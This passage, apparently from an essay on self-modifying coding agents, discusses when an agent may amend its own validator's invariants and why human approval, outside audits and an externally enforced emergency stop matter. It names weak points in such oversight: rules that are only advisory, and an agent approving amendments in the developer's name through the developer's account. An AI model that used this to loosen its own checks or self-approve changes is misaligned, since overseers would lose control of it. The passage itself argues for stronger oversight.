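Some amendments carry less risk than others. If the new invariants imply all the old ones,

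$$\bigwedge \mathcal{I}_{\text{new}} \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge \mathcal{I}_{\text{old}}$$

and nothing else in the rules or the definitions has changed, the validator can't accept any patch that it would have rejected before. A developer might let a model make such amendments without approval, though a false invariant could then block useful patches until somebody noticed. A person should approve any other amendment, including a wider editable region, a higher size limit or a new goal.

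Several recent designs keep this authority separate. Krentsel and colleagues would let an agent propose new tests after a failure but require independent authorisation for changes to the acceptance criteria. The agent in *Ouroboros* (2026) may rewrite its own code and prompts, subject to review by several models. To change the limits of that process, it must also have its plan reviewed. Its written principles include a core that it may not delete, and a human operator can stop every process at once. Such principles are advisory limits if they exist only in a document that the agent reads. The emergency stop is an enforced limit only if it works from outside the agent's software.

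Zhang and colleagues, who proved the theorem about programs that rewrite themselves, recommend regular outside audits and a human veto over self-modification. A veto is useful only if the person reads what they approve. Amendments should be much rarer than patches, so reviewing each one carefully is more realistic.

The approval also has to come from someone other than the agent. Many coding agents run under the developer's account and may be able to approve an amendment in the developer's name, so approval should require a key or device that the agent can't use.
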